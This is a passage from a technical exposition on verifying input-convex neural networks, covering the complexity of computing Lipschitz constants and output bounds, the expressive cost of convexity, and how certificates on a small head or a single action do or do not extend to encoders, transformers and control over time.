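For a vector $x$ of length 1, $f_0(x)$ is therefore how far the zonotope extends in the direction of $x$. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum of $f_0$ over the unit ball of the chosen norm, so finding it again means maximising a convex function.

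The $\ell_1$ ball is a diamond with $2d$ corners. In the example, $f_0$ equals 3, 0, 1 and 2 at the corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the $\ell_1$ constant is 3. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is a box with $2^d$ corners. At (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), $f_0$ equals 2, 4, 0 and 0, so the $\ell_\infty$ constant is 4. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking the corners works for ICNNs of any depth, with a more general polytope in place of the zonotope. Computing the $\ell_1$ constant takes polynomial time, and computing the $\ell_\infty$ constant takes $2^d$ times a polynomial. The proof solves a linear program for each corner, although evaluating $f_0$ at the corner gives the same number.

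Zonotopes also describe the margin between two ICNN scores. If both networks have at most one hidden layer and no constant terms, the first score never exceeds the second if and only if the first network's zonotope lies inside the second's. For example, the segment from the origin to (1, 1) lies inside the square with sides (2, 0) and (0, 2), so $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \le 2\max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2)$ for all $x$. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-complete in general.

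### Why the Euclidean constant is hard

A Euclidean ball has no corners to check. An exact method can list the corners of the zonotope instead, but their number grows with the number of units. The formula that counts activation patterns shows that a thousand units and ten inputs can give about $5 \times 10^{21}$ corners. For the same network, computing the $\ell_1$ constant takes 20 evaluations and computing the $\ell_\infty$ constant takes 1,024.

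Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, even for networks with one hidden layer. The result covers every $\ell_p$ norm with a fixed rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. The standard example is finding a clique, which is a set of $k$ nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of $k$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps. Under the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves this problem in $F(k)\,n^c$ steps for a computable function $F$ and the same exponent $c$ for every $k$.

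The proof uses a version of the clique problem in which each node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Each colour gets two input coordinates, and each node of that colour gets its own point on a circle in that plane. The researchers choose the arrows so that $f_0$ is highest on the unit sphere at the points that select one node per colour. They add a small bonus for each selected pair joined by an edge, so the maximum over the sphere determines whether a clique exists. A circle can hold any number of these points, so $2k$ inputs are enough for a graph of any size. The corners of a diamond or a box can't encode that many choices. Three other proofs of the Euclidean result appeared independently, one of them from a pipeline of AI agents.

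Finding the maximum of $f_0$ over the Euclidean ball is itself a verification question, so the theorem also means that an upper bound on an ICNN's output is harder to prove over a ball than over a box, where evaluating the $2^d$ corners is enough.

Approximations avoid much of this difficulty. If an algorithm returns a value between 99% and 100% of the true constant, dividing that value by 0.99 gives a valid upper bound, and the certified radius shrinks by at most 1%. For ICNNs with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues replace the zonotope with a similar one that has only about $d \log d / \varepsilon^2$ arrows, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error, and list the new zonotope's corners. The number of corners then no longer depends on the number of units. The reduction is random and succeeds with high probability, so the certificate is probabilistic. Das and colleagues also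 describe a deterministic algorithm by Cao and colleagues, but its running time still grows exponentially with $d$. With many inputs, the guarantees are much weaker. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) gives the first polynomial-time method for maximising an arbitrary norm over a zonotope with an error factor better than the order of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of arrows ($\sqrt{n}$ is about 32 for a thousand units).

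### The same questions for unrestricted networks

Without the sign condition, all these questions are W[1]-hard in the input dimension, including the minimum and the $\ell_1$ constant. Froese and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, again starting from cliques with $k$ colours. Their construction for the maximum has one input per colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes and ridges, each of height 1, with a spike wherever an input equals the number of a node of its colour and a ridge wherever two inputs have the same sum as the endpoints of an edge between their colours. The total reaches $k + k(k-1)/2$ if a clique exists, and otherwise its maximum is at least 1 lower. An ICNN can't produce these spikes, because an output that rises and then falls needs a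 negative weight.

Depth makes the problem harder. W[1] is the first in a series of classes that theorists believe to be increasingly hard, and each further hidden layer moves the problem up at least one class. Listing every linear region of a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units takes about $n^{hd}$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ for two inputs and five layers of 100 units. Even approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, and so is approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any constant factor with two.

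An unrestricted network may still happen to compute a convex function. Froese and colleagues show that this is easy to check with one hidden layer. Each unit bends the function where it switches, so the check groups the units that switch along the same line or hyperplane and adds up their bends. The danger-score network, $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, -x_2)$, passes even though it has a negative weight. Its last two units both switch at $x_2 = 0$, where their bends cancel, and the remaining unit bends upwards. But with two hidden layers, deciding whether a network is convex is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Developers who want a deep convex network should therefore design it to be convex rather than rely on detecting convexity after training.

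### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Both hardness papers also state that listing all the regions or corners is essentially the best possible method. Their proofs of this assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the October 2026 algorithms refuted, so the claim is now unproven. The hypothesis had ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $d$, the number of inputs. Known results no longer rule out a method that takes $N^{\sqrt d}$ steps on a problem of size $N$, which for 100 inputs would reduce the exponent from 100 to 10.

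W[1]-hardness, like NP-hardness, does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but the converse is not known, so FPT ≠ W[1] could hold even if the hypothesis is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses this weaker conjecture to recover many lower bounds for other problems. It also discusses Szeider's proposed replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the $k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis. This states that, in graphs whose nodes form a $k \times k$ grid, no algorithm finds a clique with one node from each row in $2^{o(k \log k)}$ steps. If it is true, the exponent for finding cliques must again grow in proportion to $k$, so enumeration would again be essentially optimal.

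For networks with many inputs, an older conjecture gives almost the same lower bound as before. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which states that no algorithm solves every logic formula of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps for $n$ variables. That exponent grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $n^{0.99}$, so it is consistent with the hypothesis. The reduction from 3-SAT to verification produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's, so under this hypothesis no verifier can settle every network with $L$ non-zero weights in $2^{L^{0.99}}$ steps.

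Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, is far too slow at realistic sizes to help a verifier. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates the size at which it would overtake the best existing methods. Even after several improvements to the method, the crossover is at about $2^{420}$ clauses, or $10^{126}$, for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. The estimate for general 3-SAT is $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Majdoddin also proves that an algorithm with the same basic structure gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, however much its constants are improved.

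### Rewriting a network to make its minimum a convex problem

The min-max form that Anderson and colleagues studied is

$$g(x) = \min_{1 \le i \le m}\ \max_{1 \le j \le n}\ (a_{ij} \cdot x + b_{ij}),$$

with $m$ convex pieces of $n$ linear functions each. To turn the search for its minimum over a polytope $Cx \le c$ into one convex problem, they first replace the single input with a probability distribution over inputs and minimise the average output. An average can't be lower than the lowest output, so the minimum doesn't change. But the objective is now linear in the distribution, and a distribution with one point per piece is enough. If point $i$ has probability $\lambda_i$, write $x_i$ for the point multiplied by $\lambda_i$. The problem becomes

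$$\min\ \sum_i \eta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{ij}\cdot x_i + b_{ij}\lambda_i \le \eta_i, \quad Cx_i \le \lambda_i c, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

which is a linear program.

For example, $g(x) = \min(|x + 1|,\ |x - 1| + 0.5)$ has two valleys between −2 and 2, with minimum values of 0 at $x = -1$ and 0.5 at $x = 1$. Gradient descent from $x = 2$ stops in the shallower valley. In the linear program, the objective is at least $0.5\lambda_2$, so the optimal solution puts all the probability on the first piece and gives the true minimum at $x = -1$.

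Anderson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car approaching an intersection. They trained a min-max policy with $m = n = 10$ to imitate an expert on 500 trajectories. Its inputs were the positions and speeds of the car and another vehicle crossing its path. They used the method to prove that the car brakes in every state in a box that covers the other vehicle's approach and crossing. They also compared the method with α,β-CROWN on handwritten 3s and 8s. With $m = n = 15$, each check took 0.48 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN took 3.67 seconds on a standard network of similar accuracy with 100 hidden units. The certified radii were also larger, but they had trained the two models against attacks of different sizes, so the architecture may not be the only reason.

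The difficulty of verification now depends on the length of the list of linear functions. An ICNN is a min-max function with a single piece, but writing out that piece for a thousand units and ten inputs could take $5 \times 10^{21}$ linear functions or more. The ICNN's own linear program avoids the list by using one variable per unit. Even the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is simple to compute from the full list. Anderson (2024) proves in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* that it equals the length of the longest $a_{ij}$, provided that each linear function determines the output somewhere. The same formula works for any norm if length is measured in the dual norm.

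The maximum of a min-max function is still hard to find, because any 3-SAT formula can be written as one. Each clause becomes the maximum of three terms, with $x$ for a variable and $1 - x$ for its negation, and the function is the minimum over all clauses. Over inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. An upper limit on the output is easier to prove for the reversed, max-min form used in Two-Level Lattice networks.

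### Which cases remain open

The table gives the difficulty of each question for each architecture. "FPT" means fixed-parameter tractable, and the parameter for both FPT and W[1]-hardness is the input dimension. The hardness results for ICNNs and unrestricted networks hold even with one hidden layer, and the polynomial and FPT results for ICNNs hold at any depth. For the min-max form, time is measured against the number of linear functions in the list.

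| Question | ICNN | Unrestricted ReLU network | Min-max form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output on a polytope | Polynomial | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | Polynomial |
| Highest output on a box | NP-hard, FPT | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard |
| Highest output on a Euclidean ball | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard |
| Margin between two scores | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard |
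| $\ell_1$ Lipschitz constant | Polynomial | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | Polynomial if no function is redundant |
| $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant | NP-hard, FPT | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | Polynomial if no function is redundant |
| Euclidean Lipschitz constant | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | Polynomial if no function is redundant |

Das and colleagues leave open whether computing the Euclidean constant of an ICNN is in W[1]. Froese and colleagues show only that the case of one hidden layer is in W[P], a larger class. Proving that the problem is in W[1] would settle its classification but wouldn't help anyone compute the constant. A designer would gain more from a further restriction on the weights that makes computing the constant fixed-parameter tractable, and Das and colleagues suggest looking for one.

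The best possible exponent for the W[1]-hard entries is also open again. An algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $d$ or a proof of the $k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis would settle the question, in opposite directions. Anderson and colleagues leave open how to find compact min-max versions of existing ReLU networks. A method that worked quickly on typical trained networks, even if not on all, would let developers find exact minimums without searching through cases.

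## How much expressive power is given up

A solver can find an input-convex neural network's exact minimum because the network computes only convex functions. If the target function is convex, as in some physical minimization problems, this restriction excludes only incorrect functions. For other targets, it limits accuracy, and adding units or data cannot remove that limit.

### A pattern no convex score can separate

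Suppose a machine has two dials that run from −1 to 1, and a detector should flag every setting where both dials are on the same side of zero. This is a version of the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Let the detector flag a setting when a convex score $f$ is positive. Three steps show that it must make mistakes:

1. The settings (−1, 0.2) and (0.2, −1) have opposite signs, so $f$ must be at most 0 at both.
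2. Their midpoint is (−0.4, −0.4), where convexity makes $f$ at most the average of those two scores, and so at most 0.
3. Both dials are negative at the midpoint, so $f$ should be positive there, which is a contradiction.

Flipping the sign of the output doesn't help, because (1, 0.2) and (−0.2, −1) lead to the same contradiction with the classes exchanged.

The textbook version of exclusive-or has only four points, the corners of the square, and a convex score can separate them. The function $|x_1 + x_2|$ is 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and 2 at the other two corners. With a threshold of 2/3, this score classifies five-sixths of the square correctly but misclassifies some points between the corners, so a handful of labelled examples might not reveal the errors.

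A feature map can help. Pfrommer and colleagues describe one class clustered around the origin and another surrounding it in a ring. A convex score can flag the ring but not the cluster, because the unflagged inputs form a convex set, and any convex set that contains the ring also contains its centre. If the network also receives the absolute value of each input, it can flag either class. For the dials, the score $|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1| - |x_2|$ is convex in these extended features. It is 0 when the signs agree and negative when they differ, so adding a tiny constant gives a detector that is almost always right. But every correctly flagged setting has a tiny score, so the certified radius, which is proportional to the score, is close to zero.

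### What an ICNN can represent

Within the convex functions, ICNNs are universal. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, prove that they can approximate any convex function with a finite Lipschitz constant as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set. The proof has two steps. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, so the maximum of enough tangent planes comes close to it. An ICNN can then compute that maximum exactly, by comparing one more linear function in each layer. For three linear functions,

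$$\max(\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3) = \ell_3 + \max\big(0,\ \max(0,\, \ell_1 - \ell_2) + \ell_2 - \ell_3\big).$$

The only weight between hidden units is 1, and the direct weights from the input supply everything that has a minus sign.

An ICNN can also be far more compact than a list of tangent planes. Five tangents approximate $x^2$ between −1 and 1 to within 1/16, and an ICNN can compute their maximum with four ReLUs and a linear term. 80 ReLUs are therefore enough to approximate the sum of 20 such squares, each of a different input. Writing that approximation as a single maximum would take $5^{20}$ linear functions, or about $10^{14}$. Chen and colleagues show more generally that $K$ units can replace about $2^K$ linear functions if there are enough inputs for the units to switch independently.

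### Convex functions that need a larger ICNN

Universality does not limit how large an ICNN must be. A ReLU network may compute a convex function with fewer units or layers than any ICNN by using negative weights whose effects cancel.

*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) proves that any convex function computed by a network with one hidden layer can also be computed by an ICNN of the same width. Each hidden unit bends the function along its own line or hyperplane, so a negative output weight would leave a downward bend that no other unit could cancel.

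The result fails with two hidden layers. Gagneux and colleagues give a counterexample with two units in each. Writing $p_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $p_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, it is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, -p_1 + p_2 - 1) + \max(0,\, 2p_1 + p_2 - 0.5).$$

The weight of −1 on $p_1$ breaks the sign condition, but the function is still convex. The first term is active only when $p_2$ exceeds 1, and the second term is then active too. As $x_1$ rises past zero, the first term falls at a rate of 1 and the second rises at a rate of 2, so the total still bends upwards. No ICNN with two hidden layers of two units can compute this function, but a larger ICNN can.

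The differences in depth can be much greater. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that an ICNN needs exactly $n - 1$ hidden layers to compute the maximum of $n$ inputs, so the one-at-a-time construction above is the shallowest possible. An ordinary network can instead compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the larger values in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 inputs, this takes 10 hidden layers, while an ICNN needs 1,023. Each comparison uses the identity $\max(a, b) = b + \max(0, a - b)$, which subtracts $b$. An ICNN can subtract an input but not the result of an earlier comparison.

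The proof uses the same geometry as the zonotopes in the previous section. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to the polytope whose corners are their slopes. For the maximum of $n$ inputs, that polytope is a simplex with $n$ corners, which is a triangle for three inputs and a tetrahedron for four. Adding functions in an ICNN adds their polytopes, and a ReLU joins a polytope to one extra point. Adding polytopes of other shapes never produces a simplex, so each layer can contribute only one corner.

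Negative weights also allow a network to subtract polytopes, which removes the obstacle. In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove that a network with two hidden layers can exactly reproduce a ReLU network of any depth. This makes the gap in depth as large as it could be, but the known constructions need very wide layers. *Two hidden layers suffice* (2026) gives a direct construction for the maximum of $N$ inputs, whose second layer has $2^{O(N \log N)}$ units. Some gaps in depth appear in much narrower networks. For every $k$, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary network can compute with two hidden layers and on the order of $k^2$ units, but that no ICNN with $k$ hidden layers can compute.

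These theorems matter less for design than they might seem to. They cover only exact representation, not how closely a shallower ICNN could approximate the same function. The bound for the maximum also depends on the choice of unit. If each unit outputs the larger of two convex functions $a$ and $b$, instead of a ReLU, the tournament works again, and Bakaev and colleagues note that earlier work by Juan Valerdi implies a depth proportional to $\log n$. The network stays convex, and a linear program can still find its minimum, with the constraints $z \ge a$ and $z \ge b$ on each unit's output $z$.

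### Predicting several steps ahead

Control imposes a tighter restriction. A controller that plans ahead feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. A convex function of a convex function is guaranteed to be convex only if the outer function never decreases, so all weights on the state must be non-negative, including those on connections directly from the input. Chen and colleagues keep the actions unrestricted by giving the network both $u$ and $-u$ for each action $u$. They can't do this for predicted states, because the negative of a convex prediction is concave.

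The model therefore can't predict that a higher value of any state variable now will lead to a lower value of another later. Chen and colleagues expect this to cost little, since their network also receives several past states. That is plausible for a building, where a warmer room now usually means a warmer room later. For a system that oscillates, it depends on how far back the past states go. The position of a mass on a spring, measured at regular intervals, follows

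$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1},$$

where $\omega$ is the angle the oscillation advances per interval. The weight on $x_{t-1}$ is negative, so a model that receives only the last two positions can't represent this motion. A model whose memory covers a full period can, because it can predict each position from those about one period earlier, using only non-negative weights.

Bakaev and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with no negative weights, whatever its size, can't approximate the larger of two inputs on the unit square beyond a certain accuracy, even though that function is convex and never decreases. For any fixed actions, a multi-step model is a network of this kind in its state variables, so it can't accurately learn a quantity that depends on the temperature of the hotter of two rooms unless its designers supply that maximum as an input.

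### Differences of two convex networks

Subtracting one ICNN from another removes the limit on expressive power. Every ReLU network with one hidden layer is such a difference, as the previous section showed, and these networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set. For the dials, the difference

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$$

is positive exactly when both dials are on the same side of zero. It takes four ReLUs, two for each absolute value.

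But finding the minimum is hard again. On the square of dial settings, this function has two minima of −2, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and it is 0 halfway between them. Adding $0.1x_1$ raises the first to −1.9 and lowers the second to −2.1. A common method for such problems replaces the subtracted function with its tangent plane at the current point, minimises the resulting convex function, and repeats. The value never rises, but from (0.5, −0.5) the method goes to (1, −1) and stays there, missing the lower minimum. With 40 inputs in 20 such pairs, there are about a million combinations of minima. Each pair is easy to solve separately, but further terms can link the pairs so that each pair's best choice depends on the others.

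Expressive power and tractability can conflict. Suppose one fast procedure could convert any ReLU network with one hidden layer into a member of some family of networks, and another could find the exact minimum of any member over a box. We could then verify every ReLU network with one hidden layer quickly by converting it and minimising the result, which is impossible unless P = NP. So any family that is easy to minimise must either leave out some functions that these ReLU networks compute or lack a fast way to convert them.

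The argument applies in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick answers for particular trained networks. It holds only when the number of inputs can grow, because with two or three inputs a verifier can list every linear region of a shallow network in polynomial time. A family can still be both universal and easy to minimise if its members may be enormous, as with the min-max form. The argument also doesn't imply that a tractable network will be less accurate on a given task, since the task may not need the missing functions. For example, if a robot's reward is concave in the action but not in the state, a partially input-convex network loses no expressive power that the task needs.

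### Why separating the training data proves little

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that convexity is less restrictive in high dimensions than pictures in the plane suggest. They call two sets of points convexly separable if some convex set contains all of one and none of the other, and they prove that an ICNN can then classify every point correctly. For $M$ points of one class and $N$ of the other, all drawn uniformly at random from a box in $d$ dimensions, the probability of separability is at least

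$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\Big)^d,$$

and it is 1 if $d \ge M + N$.

The guarantee for $d \ge M + N$ applies equally to linear classifiers, because the proof relies on a flat boundary between the classes. Both classes also come from the same distribution, so the labels are arbitrary. A network that fits them perfectly has memorised them and will be right half the time on new points.

The theorem also doesn't settle the case of real photographs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images each of cats and dogs, with 3,072 numbers per image, so $d$ is less than $M + N$ and the formula gives a probability of practically zero. Pfrommer and colleagues tested separability directly. For every cat image, they solved a convex problem to find how closely a weighted average of all the dog images could match it, and they did the same for every dog image using the cats. No average reproduced its target,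 and the smallest error, summed over the 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 52. Some ICNN can therefore classify the whole training set correctly.

Such a classifier can fit the training set perfectly and still do no better than chance on test images. One example labels an image a dog if it is a weighted average of the training images of dogs, and a cat otherwise. It makes no mistakes on the training set. But Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images, so this classifier would call every test image a cat and score 50%.

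The ICNNs that Pfrommer and colleagues trained fell well short of a perfect fit. The network that protected cats reached 73.4% accuracy on training data, and one that protected dogs reached 77.2% on training data and 63.9% on test data. Since a perfect convex fit exists, convexity can't explain the training errors, which must come from limited network size or poor training. Standard methods for choosing initial weights assume an average of zero, which non-negative weights can't have, so the researchers used small positive values found by trial and error. Better training would raise accuracy on training images, but might not raise it on test images.

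### Comparisons in control and forecasting

Convex networks come closest to matching ordinary ones where physics or economics gives a reason to expect a convex relationship. Chen and colleagues simulated a 12-storey office building, trained models on ten months of data to predict its energy use, and tested them on the next two months. They then used each model to choose temperature settings six hours ahead. One of the models is linear and represents the building as a simple electrical circuit.

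| Model | Prediction error | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.240 | 4.07% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.051 | 11.73% |
| Input-convex recurrent network | 0.054 | 23.25% |

The convex network's error was about 6% higher than the ordinary network's, but planning with it saved twice as much energy. Chen and colleagues planned with gradient steps on both networks, and on the ordinary network those steps could stop at a poor local minimum. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the planning problem solvable. However, the test covered only one simulated building and gave a single error figure for each model, so the 0.003 difference in error could be due to chance.

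In four simulated robot tasks, the same researchers' convex models also achieved higher reward than an earlier method based on ordinary networks. That method tried 100 random action sequences and kept the best, whereas the convex models used gradient steps, so the result reflects the choice of planner as well as network.

Research on building control has since moved to larger architectures. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and Jiang, 2026) presents a transformer made convex in its inputs by replacing the usual attention mechanism, which multiplies computed values together, with one that adds them. In simulations of a residential and a commercial building, it predicted about as accurately as an input-convex LSTM, an older recurrent design. It planned eight hours ahead more than five times as fast as the LSTM, with similar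 energy costs and comfort. Both models are convex, so the comparison shows that switching to the transformer lost little accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to convexity.

Whether a convex network suits power-plant scheduling can depend on the kind of adjustments an operator makes after demand is known. The operator must first choose which plants to switch on, then adjust their output later. According to *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026), the later cost is a convex function of the first decision if the adjustments are continuous, so an ICNN is the right kind of function to estimate it. If the adjustments include on/off choices, the cost is generally not convex, and an ICNN may estimate it too high or too low. The method therefore adds a correction loop, which bounds how far the final schedule is from the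 best one even if the network is inaccurate.

### What would measure the cost at scale

The strictest comparison of the two designs at equal size is the theorem by Gagneux and colleagues, which fixes the number of layers and the units in each. Liu and colleagues matched layers and widths in their small test on $x^2$, but that target is convex. The applied comparisons match the models less closely. In the robot tasks, both models had two layers and the same amount of data, but the convex one had extra direct connections and received every action twice, so it had more weights for the same width. For the cat and dog photographs, the convex classifier had five convolutional layers and the randomised-smoothing baseline had a 40-layer network, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to convexity alone.

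A fair test would give each architecture the same parameter count, training data, computing time and number of tuning attempts, with the choice of initial weights included in the tuning. It would repeat every run with several random seeds and cover a wide range of network sizes. The task should be one where nobody knows in advance whether the target is convex. Predicting human preferences from a language model's frozen features would qualify, and it would be directly relevant to reward models.

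The test should also include a difference of two ICNNs. Each half has the same sign constraints as a single ICNN, so the model is probably about as hard to train, but it can represent non-convex functions. If it matched the unrestricted network as size increased while the single ICNN levelled off at a higher error, convexity would be the likely cause of the single ICNN's higher error. If both levelled off at a higher error, the likelier cause would be the difficulty of training with non-negative weights, which better initialisation might reduce.

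## Whether a guarantee on one component reaches the whole system

In a reward model built on a frozen language model, a small head that may be easy to verify takes its features from a large encoder that isn't easy to verify. The head's certificate covers changes to those features, but users care about changes to the text, sound or sensor readings that enter the encoder, and about what happens after the system acts.

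### Backwards through an encoder

Suppose the head's top score leads by 2, and no score can change by more than 5 per unit of change in the features. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 10 per unit, so the prediction stays the same for any feature change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2. If the encoder magnifies input changes by at most a factor $L$, the prediction is guaranteed for any input change smaller than $0.2/L$.

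The simplest bound on $L$ multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For an encoder with 24 layers, each with a constant of 1.5, the product is $1.5^{24}$, or about 16,800, and the guaranteed input radius is about 0.000012. Improving the head barely helps, since doubling its margin raises the radius to 0.000024. To guarantee a radius of 0.1 with this head, the encoder's constant would have to be at most 2, which allows each layer an average of only 1.03.

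The product is usually far too high, because each layer's constant measures the stretch only in the direction that layer stretches most, and these directions seldom line up. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

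Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can overstate how much a function's output can change from its value at a particular input. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) instead uses an "anchored" constant, the largest average slope between that input and any other point. For the activation function tanh, the global constant is 1, but the anchored constant at 2 is less than 0.582.

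They also derive a certificate that resembles the tangent-plane certificate for convex networks. If the margin is $m$, its slope at the input is $g$, and that slope changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, then after a change of size $r$ the margin is at least

$$m - gr - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}r^2.$$

For $m = 2$ and $g = \kappa = 1$, this stays positive up to $r = \sqrt5 - 1$, about 1.24. The last term is unnecessary for a convex margin, which never bends downwards. For a deep network, though, the bound on $\kappa$ includes the head's curvature multiplied by the square of the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so a loose constant weakens the guarantee even more here. The method also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLUs, and the experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

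Semidefinite programs, a class of convex problems, give accurate bounds but scale poorly. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), estimates based on sampled slopes scale well and are often close to the true value, but they aren't guaranteed bounds.

Developers can avoid the problem by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, so the feature radius of 0.2 also holds in full at the input. Brau and colleagues describe this as by far the most common design for Lipschitz-bounded networks. But it constrains the encoder, and an exactly trained head is appealing because it works with an encoder that somebody else has already trained without that constraint.

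Some researchers therefore limit the guarantee to the features, as Feng and colleagues did with speech. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting errors in transformer-based language classifiers, also certifies a region around the internal representation rather than the text.

### Tighter bounds for transformers

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants cannot bound a standard transformer over all inputs, because its attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. These layers multiply quantities computed from different tokens, and a product gets steeper without limit as its factors grow, just as $x^2$ does. To get a bound, researchers must either restrict the inputs to a bounded region or change the architecture.

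Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. Their largest models had 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, one of these models predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for the baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which is useless as a certificate. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the matching model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. The bound is therefore probably far too loose, but nobody has proved a much tighter one.

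Bounds for particular inputs are improving. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound that depends on how a head spreads its attention. On 5,000 images, it was tighter than earlier bounds for every head and layer of a large vision transformer. But this comparison concerns the slope at each image, and a certificate needs a bound that holds throughout a region.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) bounds the output of one attention head at a time over a region of inputs. A head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' "values". Ataei proves that multiplying the query by the keys is what makes the exact worst case hard to compute. If the query is fixed and each token varies within a box or an ellipsoid, the computation takes polynomial time. If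 the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens.

For that harder case, Ataei uses a convex relaxation that jointly tracks where the head attends and what it reads there. Halving the permitted changes cuts the bound on the relaxation's error to about a quarter, while the output's true range only halves, so the certificate becomes nearly exact for small changes. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei attributes the other methods' looser bounds to the same cause as the loose products above. They bound one operation at a time and add up the separate worst cases, even when no single input can produce them all.

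A factor of 20 on each head is a substantial gain, but these certificates cover changes to the token features that one head reads, not changes to the model's input. They cannot yet be extended to the input of a language model, because general verifiers still work poorly on transformers far smaller than the encoders behind reward models, which can have billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues report that nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

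### Forwards in time

A guarantee on each action can also fail to cover the sequence of actions. Suppose a cart travels at 8 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. A safety layer forbids any action that would hit the wall within the next second. Coasting is allowed because it leaves the cart 2 metres from the wall. But in the following second the cart would cover 7 metres even under full braking, so no permitted action remains and it crashes.

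A better rule looks at the stopping distance. If $v$ is the speed, $d$ the distance to the wall and $b$ the braking rate, the cart can stop in time when

$$v^2 \le 2bd.$$

Full braking preserves this condition, so a cart that meets it at the start always has a permitted action and never hits the wall. At 6 metres per second, the cart needs 9 metres to stop, so 10 metres is enough. A projection layer can enforce the rule on every action.

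The proof depends on the braking rate $b$, which varies with the floor as well as the cart. On a wet floor that halves $b$, the cart needs 18 metres to stop and crashes, even though the controller follows its rule. The proof also depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 1 metre, a reading of 10 metres could mean a true distance of only 9, which is exactly what the cart needs to stop.

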